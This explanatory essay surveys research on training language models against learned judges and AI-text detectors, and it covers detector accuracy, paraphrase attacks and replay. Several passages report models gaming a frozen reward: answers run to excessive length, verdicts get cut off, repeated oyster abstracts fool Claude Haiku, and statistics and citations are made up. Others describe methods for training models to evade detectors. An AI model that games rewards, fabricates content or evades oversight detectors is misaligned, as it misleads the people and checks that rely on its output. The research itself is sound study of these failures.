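In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, a stronger model, rather than human experts. To test a fixed judge, they fine-tuned a small model on GPT-5-Chat's answers, trained a judge to tell the two models' answers apart, then froze the judge and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the small model was exploiting the judge with answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or parts of words), close to the maximum length allowed and quite unlike GPT-5-Chat's usual style. When the judge was trained alongside the small model, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

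Ye and colleagues don't explain why length in particular became excessive. A likely reason is that GPT-5-Chat's answers were longer than the small model's during the judge's training, and the frozen judge had no training examples of answers that were too long.

The same failure is easier to follow when the reward is a simple formula. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) rewarded a model for the number of case citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of its answers. They chose features which make a text look like a lawyer's work whether or not it is correct. As the average reward climbed from about −0.5 to 1.7, the model's accuracy on 320 yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50%, which is chance level, to 7%.

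Most of that fall came from missing answers. The model had to give its verdict on the last line, but its text grew until it hit a length limit, which cut that line off. The share of responses with a usable verdict dropped from 90% to 11%. The model was right on 66% of the roughly 35 questions it still answered, but that is too few questions to show whether its legal reasoning had changed. A higher limit might have brought back many of the verdicts, but Sahoo and Shenk did not test this. Nothing in the training discouraged the model from leaving out the verdict, because a long essay without one earned as high a reward as an essay with a correct one.

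They also checked the form of the trained model's citations. Every case name they extracted from one set of its answers had the form of a real case name, but a lawyer would have to look up each case to learn whether it exists.

Bou and colleagues gave their frozen judge more help in an experiment separate from the one on grants. The generator had to write a believable research abstract without being given a title or a subject. The reference answers were 5,000 biomedical abstracts. The researchers told the judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, that the real abstracts were medical or biomedical. It saw each generated abstract next to a real one and had to pick the real one. The generator earned a reward of 1 if Haiku picked wrongly and 0 if correctly.

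The reward rose steadily. By the end of training, 125 of the 128 abstracts the researchers inspected were about Pacific oysters exposed to microplastics. This topic belongs to environmental toxicology, outside the biomedical field the generator was supposed to find.

Bou and colleagues print two of the oyster abstracts in full. The wording and most of the measurements differ, but both studies last 28 days and use oysters with a mean shell length of 57.2 mm. Both abstracts earned the full reward, although one first describes the exposure as continuous and later as five days a week.

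Haiku could not have detected the repetition, because it judged one pair at a time with no memory of earlier pairs, and a single abstract about oysters is not suspicious. A judge retrained on the generator's latest output would soon learn to label abstracts about oysters as generated. It is harder to explain why Haiku accepted a subject that its instructions should have led it to reject. Perhaps the dense detail, with a number and an error margin for almost everything, influenced its judgment more than the topic did.

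The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the judge, because the co-trained judge differed from the frozen one, Haiku, in other ways. It was a different model, had trained on the reference abstracts, read one abstract at a time and gave graded scores, while Haiku gave only 0 or 1. Any of these differences might have helped it avoid the oysters. Ye and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because both judges started from the same small model, though they trained on different schedules.

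### A contest with unseen detectors

A shared task called Voight-Kampff has pitted text generators against detectors every year since 2024. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) explains that the name comes from the machine in *Blade Runner* that tells humans from replicants. Some teams submit detectors, and others, at the ELOQUENT workshop, submit machine-written texts meant to pass for human. The teams writing texts can't see the detectors in advance, so they need a stand-in if they want to train against one.

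Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, trained a model against a fixed copy of a successful detector from the year before. The copy made almost no mistakes on its validation data. Before training, 1 of the model's 66 texts passed as human (1.5%). After training, 65 did (98.5%). Part of the increase came from selection, because the system could write several versions of a text and keep the one with the best score. With only one attempt per text, 39 of the 66 passed (59%).

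The model achieved this mainly by simplifying its language. Its texts shrank from an average of 551 words to 374 and became easier to read, with a smaller range of words and more repeated phrases. Tommasel and Rodriguez doubt that this made the writing more human. When they trained without a KL penalty, the output became the same tokens repeated over and over, much as Nicks and colleagues' model had produced nonsense when the penalty was weak. Their two entries came sixth and seventh against the contest's detectors, none of which the model had trained on.

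Galat and Rizoiu (2026) took the first five places, as described in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*. They found that texts evaded detection by falling outside the range of writing used to calibrate the detectors. Texts that imitated the detectors' examples of human writing almost never got past detectors retrained on machine text from earlier attacks. Most texts that fooled one family of detectors did not fool another.

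This makes sense if we remember what a detector learns. It has seen some human texts and some machine texts, and it must give a score to everything else as well, including writing that resembles neither. "Unlike the machine text in the training data" can then come out as "human". The random replies that fooled the classifier of Li and colleagues got through in a similar way, since the classifier expected machines to be dull. (The imitations that failed were evidently far from perfect, since a perfect one would escape every detector.)

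Nicks and colleagues argue from their results that people should stop relying on detectors, since anyone can train a model against a new detector as easily as against the old one. The contest only partly supports this. Galat and Rizoiu found that a detector could catch nearly all the texts produced by the previous year's winning method once it had trained on examples of them. Detectors can therefore be updated to catch a known method, but the detector a teacher or editor uses every day is a fixed classifier between updates.

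### How much a pass is worth

The figures from Tommasel and Rodriguez illustrate how much less informative a detector's verdict can become when a model is trained against it. Suppose their detector passes 98% of human texts. It passed 1.5% of the untrained model's texts, so a pass would be about 65 times as likely for a human text as for one of the model's, which is strong evidence of a human author. After training, the detector passed 98.5% of the model's texts. A pass would then be about as likely for either source, so it would provide almost no evidence of who wrote the text.

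Text that passes still lacks the features the detector relies on. If the detector is strong, many other detectors may rely on the same features, as with the best commercial detector that Nicks and colleagues trained against. Fooling a fixed classifier is therefore weak evidence of human likeness, and an AUROC far below 0.5 is evidence against human likeness.

Evading a detector is not evidence of expertise. The detectors in these experiments respond to wording and probability, and do not check whether claims are true. One sample text from the model trained against RoBERTa-large reports that all full-time students at an American university live on campus, "about 951.7 times higher than the national average of 0.10%". The average is absurd and the division is wrong, but neither error affects whether a detector classifies the text as human. The untrained model also made up statistics, so the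 training may not have made the model any less truthful, but it did not reward accuracy.

A fixed judge can be useful when something else tests the answer. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct final answers and adding a judge's scores for individual stretches of its reasoning. Even with a fixed judge, the model did better on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, than a model rewarded only for correct answers. Training the judge alongside the model improved the results further.

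## What rewriting changes and what style remains

Training can change everything about a model's text at once, so it is hard to know why a detector classifies the text differently afterward. Paraphrase experiments are easier to interpret because a program rewords a machine-written passage but keeps its content roughly the same. Researchers then run the detector on both versions. If it flags only the original, it was responding to surface features rather than to the claims or reasoning.

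### The same content with a different verdict

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, ran an influential early experiment on whether rewriting hides AI-generated text from detectors. They trained a model called DIPPER to paraphrase whole paragraphs, tried it on text from three language models, and set every detector to wrongly flag 1% of human texts. DetectGPT, a detector that compares probabilities, caught 70.3% of the GPT-2 texts before paraphrasing and 4.6% after the heaviest paraphrasing. They also tested a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's choice of words. Checking for the watermark identified all of the original texts and 57% of the paraphrases.

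This only tells us about surface wording if the meaning survived. Krishna and colleagues based their standard on novels with more than one English translation. On a measure of similarity in meaning, two translations of the same paragraph scored 0.76 on average, and random paragraphs from the same book scored 0.09. Between 88% and 99% of DIPPER's paraphrases were closer to their originals than two translations typically are to each other, and human readers broadly confirmed this. But this kind of score can stay high when a "not" is missing or a figure has changed, and such errors would matter a good deal in a grant proposal.

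The paraphrases were also somewhat worse as writing. RankGen, one of the tools in the test, scores how well a passage continues the text before it. It flagged 13.5% of GPT-2's original texts as machine-written and 28.5% of the heaviest paraphrases. Krishna and colleagues attributed the increase to the paraphrases being poorer continuations.

A detector that gives similar results before and after paraphrasing doesn't necessarily respond to substance. OpenAI's classifier caught 40.5% of one model's answers before paraphrasing and 38.1% afterward, but it missed most of the answers in both versions. OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

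A changed verdict also proves little if the content changed along with the wording. Ameen, Rafat and Islam (2026), in *Who Can You Hide Behind?*, had a language model rewrite 991 machine-written answers in the styles of 55 named authors. One commercial detector's average score fell from 68% to 11%, but the median length rose from 92 words to 428, and the researchers did not check whether the rewrites still gave the same answers. Some rewrites also repeated stretches of the named author's published writing, and those had the lowest scores, which may have been partly correct.

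### Looking up the content

Paraphrasing doesn't change a text's content, so Krishna and colleagues proposed using content to detect machine text. The company that runs a language model would store everything the model writes. Anyone with a suspicious text could then ask the company whether its records contain a close match.

Checking a text against a record of the model's past outputs works even if the model matches human experts perfectly, because its outputs would still be recorded. The limit on AUROC that Sadasivan and colleagues proved applies to detectors that have only the text, and the record is extra evidence.

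In a test with 15 million stored texts, the search found 97% of paraphrased passages modeled on old books and 80% of those modeled on Wikipedia, while wrongly matching 1% of human texts. In a smaller test, a search that counted shared words found 98% of the most heavily paraphrased GPT-2 answers, while a search by meaning found 88%. Presumably names, numbers and technical terms survive rewording because they have no good synonyms.

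The search needs about 50 words, and found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases when it had only 20. It also gets harder as the records grow, because more human texts resemble something in them by chance. On the Wikipedia-style passages, the share it found fell from 90% to 80% as the collection grew from 1 million texts to 15 million, and a popular service may answer millions of queries in a day. Each lookup also creates a privacy risk, because it reveals a little about what the model has written for other people. The method can't cover models that people download and run themselves, because nobody keeps a central record of their output.

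Regulators have since taken up the idea, but only as a supplement to watermarking. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the European Union's code of practice on marking AI-generated content expects companies that sign it to watermark all but very short texts and leaves logging optional. The first draft had required logging "where necessary", according to the law firm Freshfields. Another firm, PLMJ, reports that the code treats logging as suitable for text but insufficient on its own. In Krishna and colleagues' tests, though, heavy paraphrasing reduced detection by watermark far more than detection by searching logs. Those tests covered only one early watermark, so newer ones may hold up better.

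### Sounding human and saying the same thing

DIPPER started from a finished text and had to keep its content. A model writing from scratch has no such constraint, so it may not say what a person would have said, and making it sound more human may not fix that. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) asked nine open models to reply to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit as particular users would. They had each user's real reply, so they could measure how human a machine reply looked and how close it was in meaning to the real one.

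At first, a classifier trained to separate real replies from machine replies was right at least 85% of the time. When the researchers gave the models more information about how each user wrote, the classifier's accuracy fell by roughly ten percentage points. But the replies also became less similar to what the users had said, with median similarity falling from 0.34 to 0.28 on Bluesky and from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit.

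Pagan and colleagues had each model write twenty replies to the same post. They picked the reply closest in meaning to the real one and, separately, the reply that a classifier was most likely to take for human. The two choices were the same reply only 5% to 10% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. The researchers conclude that sounding human and matching the meaning are competing goals.

The overlap supports a weaker conclusion, that looking human and matching the real reply's meaning appear to be unrelated goals. If they competed, the same reply should be the best on both less often than chance, but this happened at least as often as chance. Picking the most human-looking reply also lost little additional meaning, with a median similarity to the real reply of 0.32 on Bluesky and 0.19 on Reddit. Picking by meaning raised these figures to 0.51 and 0.36, but it relied on the real reply,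 which a model in ordinary use would not have.

This fits the theory of a judge with limited sight, which leaves whatever the judge can't see free to drift. (The experiment used one-sentence replies, mostly from small models, and a reply can differ from what a particular person said and still be perfectly sensible. So it doesn't show that expert writing must lose substance as it becomes more human.)

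The classifier still performed well above chance after all these adjustments. Emotional tone was among the most persistent differences. A much larger model was no harder to detect than the small ones, but models trained only to predict text were usually harder to detect than versions of the same models trained to follow instructions.

### Where the machine style comes from

That last difference suggests that the machine style comes partly from **post-training**, which developers use to turn a **base model** into an assistant. A base model has learned only to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Post-training usually consists of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by reinforcement learning. Readers who recognize machine text often do so by the assistant's polished phrasing, frequent hedges, affirming remarks and very regular structure.

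*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions. Both versions continued the same human-written openings of essays, news articles, scientific abstracts, stories and opinion pieces, and the researchers kept only continuations close in length to the human original. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts as AI-written and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%.

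Anand and colleagues also compared the texts without using detectors, by measuring how much of each one appears word for word in a large collection of writing from before 2023. In all five genres, the human texts overlapped with the collection the most, the base models' texts less, and the post-trained models' texts the least.

Part of the gap in detection came from the prompts, because the base models were continuing a document while the post-trained models were answering a chat message. When Anand and colleagues gave both versions of three models the same plain document to continue, the post-trained versions still had detection rates 31 to 90 percentage points higher. Detectors may also miss base models' text because their training data came mainly from assistants. A low score may then mean that the text is unfamiliar to the detector, as it did in the Voight-Kampff contest.

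One of the best detectors passed the base models' texts nine times out of ten, but they were clearly worse than the post-trained models' texts. In a small comparison, another language model picked the post-trained version as more fluent 94% of the time and as more relevant 97% of the time.

Anand and colleagues can't say which part of post-training produces the style. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning contributes most, but their evidence is indirect, and the pattern is clear in only one of the two model families they examined.

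These findings matter for adversarial imitation because a generator initialized from a post-trained model begins with the assistant's style. A judge will probably detect that style first, since it runs through every text and takes no expertise to spot. The generator would then get much of its early reward by no longer sounding like an assistant. The KL penalty works against even this change because it keeps the generator close to the model it started from.

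### Commercial detectors in 2026

Many of the results so far come from weak detectors, and the best commercial ones are now much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, by Jabarian and Imas, tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one based on RoBERTa, the same kind of model that Nicks and colleagues trained against. The open-source detector mislabeled 30% to 69% of human texts, according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*. Pangram, one of the commercial detectors, missed at most 2% of the texts from any of four language models. It was also the only detector that could keep false accusations to 0.5% without missing many more machine texts. The commercial detectors were less accurate on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth.

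The research organization Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 well-known authors and predated ChatGPT. Three recent models each wrote two machine passages on the same topic, one from a simple request and one imitating a particular author's style.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
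| Human passages wrongly flagged (of 495) | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Plain machine passages missed (of 297) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Style imitations missed (of 297) | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |
| Imitations of scientific writing missed (of 99) | 25 | 24 | 29 |

Both conditions used the same models and topics, so style must account for most of the difference between almost no misses and 10% to 18%. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* calls the features that detectors rely on "linguistic shortcuts". Still, the detectors caught more than four fifths of the imitations. If Epoch AI had counted a verdict of "mixed" authorship as a detection, Pangram would have missed only 6% and GPTZero 9%.

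The detectors missed only 1% to 5% of the fiction imitations. They did worst on scientific writing, where Pangram missed 16 of one model's 33 imitations. Epoch AI doesn't explain why. The detectors almost never confused human and machine scientific writing when no imitation was involved, which suggests that the cause isn't a general resemblance between the two. Machine-written grant abstracts may therefore be hard to detect when a model imitates human scientists.

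No false alarms in 495 human passages is a very good result, but it doesn't show that the false alarm rate is zero. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.6% of human passages would still make no errors on 495 of them about one time in twenty. The passages were also not fully independent, because five came from each author, and established authors may not write like the students or job applicants whose work is usually checked.

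In 2023, GPTZero caught fewer than 15% of the unaltered machine texts in Krishna and colleagues' main test. It has improved since, but the texts have changed too. Two of the three models in that test, including GPT-2, were base models, and GPTZero still flagged hardly any base-model text in the 2026 comparison by Anand and colleagues. Detection may therefore have improved partly because post-training has given machine text a more recognizable style. If developers found a way to train assistants without that style, detectors could lose some of this accuracy even if nobody was trying to evade them.

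### A style that training left in place

In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews tested whether a model's writing style survives the kind of training that Nicks and colleagues used. They used StyleDetect, a detector built on a style representation. The network that produces this representation learned from texts by a large number of people, many with fewer than a hundred texts each. General tone is not enough to tell so many people apart, so the network has to pick up fine habits of writing.

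Rivera Soto and colleagues trained three open models to write Reddit comments that a detector would score as more human. They trained one version of each model against FastDetectGPT, a faster relative of DetectGPT, and another against StyleDetect. The table gives the average AUROC of four detectors on the resulting comments. Binoculars compares the probabilities that two language models give a text, and SemDetect is a control explained below.

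| | FastDetectGPT | Binoculars | SemDetect | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Trained against FastDetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Trained against StyleDetect | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

Training against FastDetectGPT pushed that detector's AUROC well below chance and also lowered Binoculars' AUROC, since both detectors rely on probabilities. StyleDetect's performance barely changed, even after training against StyleDetect itself.

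However, StyleDetect had an advantage over the other two detectors because it could compare each text with 100 samples from the original model, before any training. The samples alone can't explain the result, since the control, SemDetect, compared the meaning of the same samples instead of their style and never did better than 0.67. But the experiment measures whether a trained model still writes like the original, and an overseer who doesn't know which model produced a text can't collect samples from that model.

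In another check, Rivera Soto and colleagues found that StyleDetect worked almost as well when its samples came from a different model than the text being tested, which makes this less of a problem. They used a stricter version of the AUROC that counts only cut-offs with a false-alarm rate of up to 1%. Scores were between 0.81 and 0.92 with samples from the model that wrote the text, and between 0.75 and 0.91 with samples from a different model. Different assistants apparently share much of their style, as one would expect if the style comes from post-training. But the check appears to have used ordinary machine text, so it doesn't show how well samples from one model would help detect another that was trained to evade detection.

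Rivera Soto and colleagues argue that the direct attack fails because there is no general human style. Each person has particular habits, so a model told only to sound less like a machine has no particular person to imitate.

The style may also have remained because the training compared pairs of the model's own comments. If both comments in a pair have the same underlying style, choosing the more human one gives the model little to learn from. The result shows that one common kind of training left the style in place, but other kinds might remove it. The StyleDetect judge used as a target was also fixed.

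Rewriting finished texts reduced StyleDetect's performance a little more. DIPPER lowered its AUROC from 0.98 to 0.89, and another rewriting tool lowered it to 0.87. But both tools are language models themselves, and they left traces that made the texts easier for the probability-based detectors to catch. The second tool raised Binoculars' AUROC from 0.79 to 0.92.

### Copying particular people

If the explanation is right, a model should do better when it has a particular person to imitate. Rivera Soto and colleagues trained a paraphraser to rewrite machine text in the style of one chosen human author and to avoid detection. On single texts, it defeated all nine detectors they tried, including three based on style, and preserved most of the meaning.

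One example is a machine-written review of a blender. The original praises the blender in the tidy sentences of an assistant. The rewritten version has misspellings, stray exclamation marks and the claim that the blender is "soo much quieter than my old one". Neither blender existed, so the claim was false both before and after the rewriting. A reader who now finds it more believable has been misled by surface features alone.

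The imitation became easier to detect when the researchers averaged each detector's scores over several texts from the same source and reported the best detector's result. On blogs, about five texts were enough to detect the source. On Reddit, the imitation went undetected up to about 50 comments, while a model trained against FastDetectGPT was detectable from five.

The difference between blogs and Reddit probably arises because the paraphraser was trained only on Reddit comments. In another test on blogs, with text from newer models, the stricter AUROC was 0.59 for one text, 0.87 for five and 0.98 for ten. In a test on student essays, one way of applying the paraphraser was obvious by the third paragraph, while another was still hard to detect after five. The figures also slightly overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because an overseer wouldn't know in advance which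 of the nine to trust.

### Why a hundred texts are better than one

An example shows why pooling works. Suppose a turn of phrase, the marker, appears in 10% of human texts and 20% of machine texts, and a text is equally likely to come from either source. With one text, the best strategy is to guess "machine" if the marker is there and "human" if it isn't. This is right for 20% of machine texts and 90% of human texts, or 55% overall, which is barely better than chance.

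Suppose we have a hundred texts, all from the same source. A human source will produce about 10 texts with the marker and a machine about 20. Chance typically shifts these counts by only 3 for the human source and 4 for the machine. If we guess "machine" whenever 15 or more texts contain the marker, we are right about 92% of the time.

| Texts from the same source | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
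| 10 | 68% |
| 25 | 76% |
| 50 | 84% |
| 100 | 92% |

The expected difference between the two counts grows in proportion to the number of texts, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number. With four times as many texts, the expected difference is four times as large, but the random variation is only twice as large.

Pooling texts helps even more when false accusations must be rare. With one text, an overseer who accepts a 1% false accusation rate can flag only one in ten of the texts that contain the marker, and so catches 2% of machine texts. With a hundred texts from each source, flagging sources with the marker in at least 18 texts also gives a false accusation rate of about 1%, but it catches 73% of machine sources.

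The calculation assumes that every text comes from the same source. If a student uses a model for one essay in ten, the marker appears in 11% of the student's essays instead of 10%, and it would take almost 8,000 essays to be as sure as before.

It also assumes that all people use the marker equally often. But 10% is an average, and some people will use it in 20% of their texts. A hundred texts from such a person would contain the marker as often as a hundred from the machine, so the rule would accuse that person 92% of the time. More texts would only make the evidence against them look stronger. Real detectors combine many features, which makes a person less likely to match the machine on all of them, but this doesn't eliminate the problem. Comparing new texts with the same person's earlier writing would help. Rivera Soto and colleagues point out that schools, conferences and online platforms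 often already have several texts by the same person.

If a generator used the marker in exactly 10% of its texts, an overseer could not detect it by that marker, however many texts they examined. The number of texts an overseer needs therefore roughly measures how far an imitation is from human writing. By that measure, the paraphraser came much closer to human writing on Reddit than on blogs.

Pooling texts can also reveal failures that no single text contains, such as the repeated oyster abstracts that Claude Haiku missed. A judge that keeps training on the generator's output can learn to recognize habits too faint to identify any single text, because it trains on many of them.

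## Training against a judge that keeps learning

Unlike the frozen judges, a co-trained judge can learn from the texts that fool it. But training can then go wrong in new ways, because two models are changing at once, each in response to the other's latest behavior.

### One round of training

Bou and colleagues call their version of the method Reinforced Adversarial Learning. Their simplest task was multiplying two four-digit numbers, which makes a single round easy to follow.

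The generator gets a problem, such as 2,314 × 4,027, and makes eight attempts, each with some reasoning followed by a final number. Suppose three attempts end in the correct product, 9,318,478, and five in various wrong numbers. The judge reads the problem and one final number at a time, without the reasoning. The reward is the probability the judge assigns to that number being a reference answer. An attempt with no readable number gets no reward and is left out of the judge's training data, because stray reasoning in it would reveal that it came from the generator.

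Next, the algorithm updates the generator. It subtracts the average of the eight rewards from each one, then divides by their standard deviation. The generator becomes more likely to produce the attempts that score above zero. The update applies to the whole attempt, so reasoning that tends to lead to highly rewarded numbers becomes more common even though the judge never reads it.

Because of the division, only the relative sizes of the differences between rewards matter. Rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.54 have the same effect as rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. A judge that is close to guessing can still train the generator, as long as its slight preferences are correct. If those preferences are just noise, the division amplifies them.

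Then the judge trains. For every attempt, it gets the generator's number labeled as generated and the reference answer labeled as real. In this example, it sees 9,318,478 eleven times, eight times as real and three times as generated, while the wrong numbers only ever appear as generated. Its best response is to give the correct product a probability of 8/11, or 0.73, and the wrong numbers zero. The labels record only who produced each number, but the judge has learned to reward correctness. Once seven of the eight attempts are right, the reward for the correct product falls to 8/15, or 0.53. (A real judge can't rely on having seen the same problem before, so it has to learn something about multiplication that carries over to new problems.)

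### Why the judge might have to look deeper

In that example, the judge could tell the two sources apart only by correctness, but most writing also has surface differences. According to the **curriculum hypothesis**, the generator removes those first, so the judge must then rely on deeper differences. The formula for the ideal judge shows how this would work.

Take the experts who are right 95% of the time and the generator that is right 70% of the time, and add a difference in length. Suppose that 90% of the experts' answers are long but only 10% of the generator's, whether or not they are right. The ideal judge then gives these rewards:

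| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Long, at the start | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Short, at the start | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Any length, once the lengths match | 0.58 | 0.14 |

At the start, a long wrong answer gets a much higher reward than a short right one. Most of the generator's answers are short, and correcting a short answer raises its reward by only 0.11, while lengthening a right one raises it by 0.79. Once the generator writes long answers as often as the experts do, the judge can no longer use length to tell the two apart, and correcting an answer raises its reward by 0.43. The incentive to be right is then almost four times as large for a typical answer, although the experts and the judge's instructions have stayed the same.

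There is little direct evidence that this happens in real training. When Bou and colleagues trained their grant-writing model, the judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, while its accuracy on old ones stayed high. This pattern is consistent with the generator repeatedly finding new ways to fool the judge and the judge learning to detect them, but those ways could all have been equally shallow. To confirm the hypothesis, researchers would have to track which features the judge relied on at each stage and show that they became deeper.

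### Keeping the contest steady

The generator can also cycle between the same faults. Suppose it starts inventing facts, and the judge learns to catch them. The generator then switches to unhelpful refusals, so invented facts disappear from the judge's training data. While the judge learns to catch refusals, it may forget how to catch invented facts, and the generator can return to inventing them.

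The usual remedy is **replay**, which mixes the generator's old outputs into the judge's training. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of why it helps. A teacher model gives a good kind of answer 80% of the time. The generator gave it half the time in recent rounds, but only 20% of the time in the latest one. An ideal judge trained only on the latest round scores the good kind 2.8 points above the bad kind on a logarithmic scale. If half of the judge's generated examples come from those earlier rounds, the gap falls to 2.0. The judge still ranks the good kind higher, but one unusual round has less effect on the reward.

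Replay also makes the reward slightly wrong. A generator that already matched the experts would still get a higher reward by moving further from its old mistakes, until those mistakes dropped out of the stored examples. Ma and colleagues prove that replay makes the reward more accurate if it removes more noise than it adds error. This nearly restates the question, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

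They trained students on the answers of GPT-5 Chat, with and without replay, giving the judge the same number of examples each time. In the run they analyzed most closely, the judge's accuracy on fresh answers fell below 50% six times in 748 updates without replay and once with it. Students trained with replay got higher ratings in all 24 combinations of student, test set and rating model. The average gains were between 1 and 2 points on a 100-point scale. Because these comparisons share prompts and students, they amount to far fewer than 24 independent confirmations.

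Cai and colleagues found a larger effect. Their method, RARO, draws half of the judge's examples from earlier rounds. When they turned this off, the judge's performance began to swing severely after about 300 steps, and eventually the judge stopped choosing between answers.

The tie option in RARO's comparisons also helps keep training steady. In the mathematics experiments, the judge received a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for picking the generator's. The generator received 1 if the judge picked its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.

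Ties help once the generator has caught up with the expert. A judge that must choose can then only guess, so each of the generator's answers earns 0 or 1 at random, and training pushes the generator toward answers that won by chance. If the judge declares a tie, every answer earns the same 0.6, so training leaves the generator unchanged. The judge has an incentive to declare a tie when it is unsure, because a guess earns it more on average only if the guess is more than 55% likely to be right. After about 150 steps, the judge declared a tie in around 70% of comparisons.

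The weakness of the tie option is that the judge can always declare a tie, which guarantees it 0.55 each time but teaches the generator nothing. Training ended up this way when Cai and colleagues either removed replay or stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict. The table shows how removing one part of the method at a time affected the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath, a large collection of mathematics problems.

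| Version of RARO | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.3% |
| Separate models as generator and judge | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Judge sees one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Judge does not reason first | 35.9% |
| No replay | 35.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning reached 35.7%, so without replay or a reasoning judge the method was no better than plain imitation. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the drop from removing replay is fairly convincing, but the drop from removing ties could be chance.

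Bou and colleagues did not need pairs or ties. Their judge read one answer at a time, as in the version that did badly for Cai and colleagues, but they used its probability directly as the reward. An uncertain judge then gives every answer about 0.5 instead of a random 0 or 1, which removes the same source of noise. They worried more that the judge would improve too quickly and give everything the generator wrote a reward near zero. They therefore skipped the judge's update whenever its recent accuracy exceeded a threshold, usually 75%, but limited how many updates they skipped in a row. They used replay only in the experiment on grant abstracts, where they also smoothed the reward by scoring with a slowly moving average of the judge's past versions.

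### A student that copied less and scored higher

Ye and colleagues used their frozen judge only for comparison. In their main method, generative adversarial distillation, the judge keeps learning. (Distillation means training one model on another's outputs.) The "expert" was GPT-5-Chat, itself a language model, so the experiment can show whether a model learns more than wording from a judge, but not whether it learns human expertise.

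They first fine-tuned each student briefly on GPT-5-Chat's answers and trained the judge at the same time. Without this fine-tuning, the judge could too easily tell the student from GPT-5-Chat. When the judge was poorly prepared, the student hardly improved after the fine-tuning. They mainly compared the results with those of a student that was only fine-tuned, on the same 200,000 answers.

The fine-tuned student shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat, but the judge-trained student got better ratings. GPT-4o scored each answer against one of its own, where 50 means the two are equally good. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 52.1 after training with the judge and 50.6 after fine-tuning alone, while GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7. In nearly every human comparison, the judge-trained student won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time.

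So the student didn't succeed by repeating its teacher's phrases. Ye and colleagues use a toy experiment to suggest one reason for its success. The teacher's outputs formed several clusters, but the student could produce only one. Fine-tuning spread the student's outputs across all the teacher's clusters and the gaps between them. The judge-trained student settled on a part of the teacher's range that it could reproduce well. A small language model may likewise do better by accurately imitating part of a large one.

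It is less clear that the student learned substance. Ye and colleagues credit the result to the teacher's "global stylistic characteristics", which are still surface features. The 14-billion-parameter student's answers were also longer, averaging 439 tokens on the main test set, compared with 329 for GPT-5-Chat and 319 for the fine-tuned student. GPT-4o was instructed to consider the "level of detail", which may have favored the longer answers.

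The extra length is also hard to explain under the curriculum hypothesis. Length is about the easiest difference for a judge to detect, and this judge kept learning, yet the student's answers ended up a third longer than its teacher's. For each student, the researchers reported the highest-rated version of acceptable length, which may have selected for longer answers. The student was improving but remained far from indistinguishable from its teacher. In the run without replay that Ma and colleagues analyzed, the judge ranked the teacher's answer above the student's in 89% of comparisons, averaged over training.

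When Ma and colleagues repeated the method with two student models and three other rating models, it beat fine-tuning by an average of 0.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the pairing.

Generative adversarial distillation helped only a little in a test on competition mathematics. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GPT-5.2 as the teacher. The method raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 24.2% to 27.5%. When GPT-5.2 scored the student's answers directly, accuracy rose to 62.5%. The student was clearly capable of improving much more, but the learned judge gave it little useful feedback.

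Short training may explain part of this. The judge had only around 500 rounds to learn what good mathematics looks like, because training made one pass over about 17,000 problems in batches of 32, while GPT-5.2 could already assess the answers. The kind of judge may matter too. Ye and colleagues' judge gives a score without writing any reasoning, and Cai and colleagues found that their own judge was useless on mathematics unless it reasoned first.

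### Mathematics without a verifier

Cai and colleagues, who presented RARO at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested it on two kinds of math problems. Countdown is a number puzzle where the model must combine four numbers to make 24, using each number once. GPT-5 wrote the reference answers. DeepMath covers a much broader range of problems, and checking an answer often means solving the problem again. The table gives accuracy in percent by model size.

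| Training method | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 3B | DeepMath, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 44.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7 | 35.7 | 39.0 | 42.3 |
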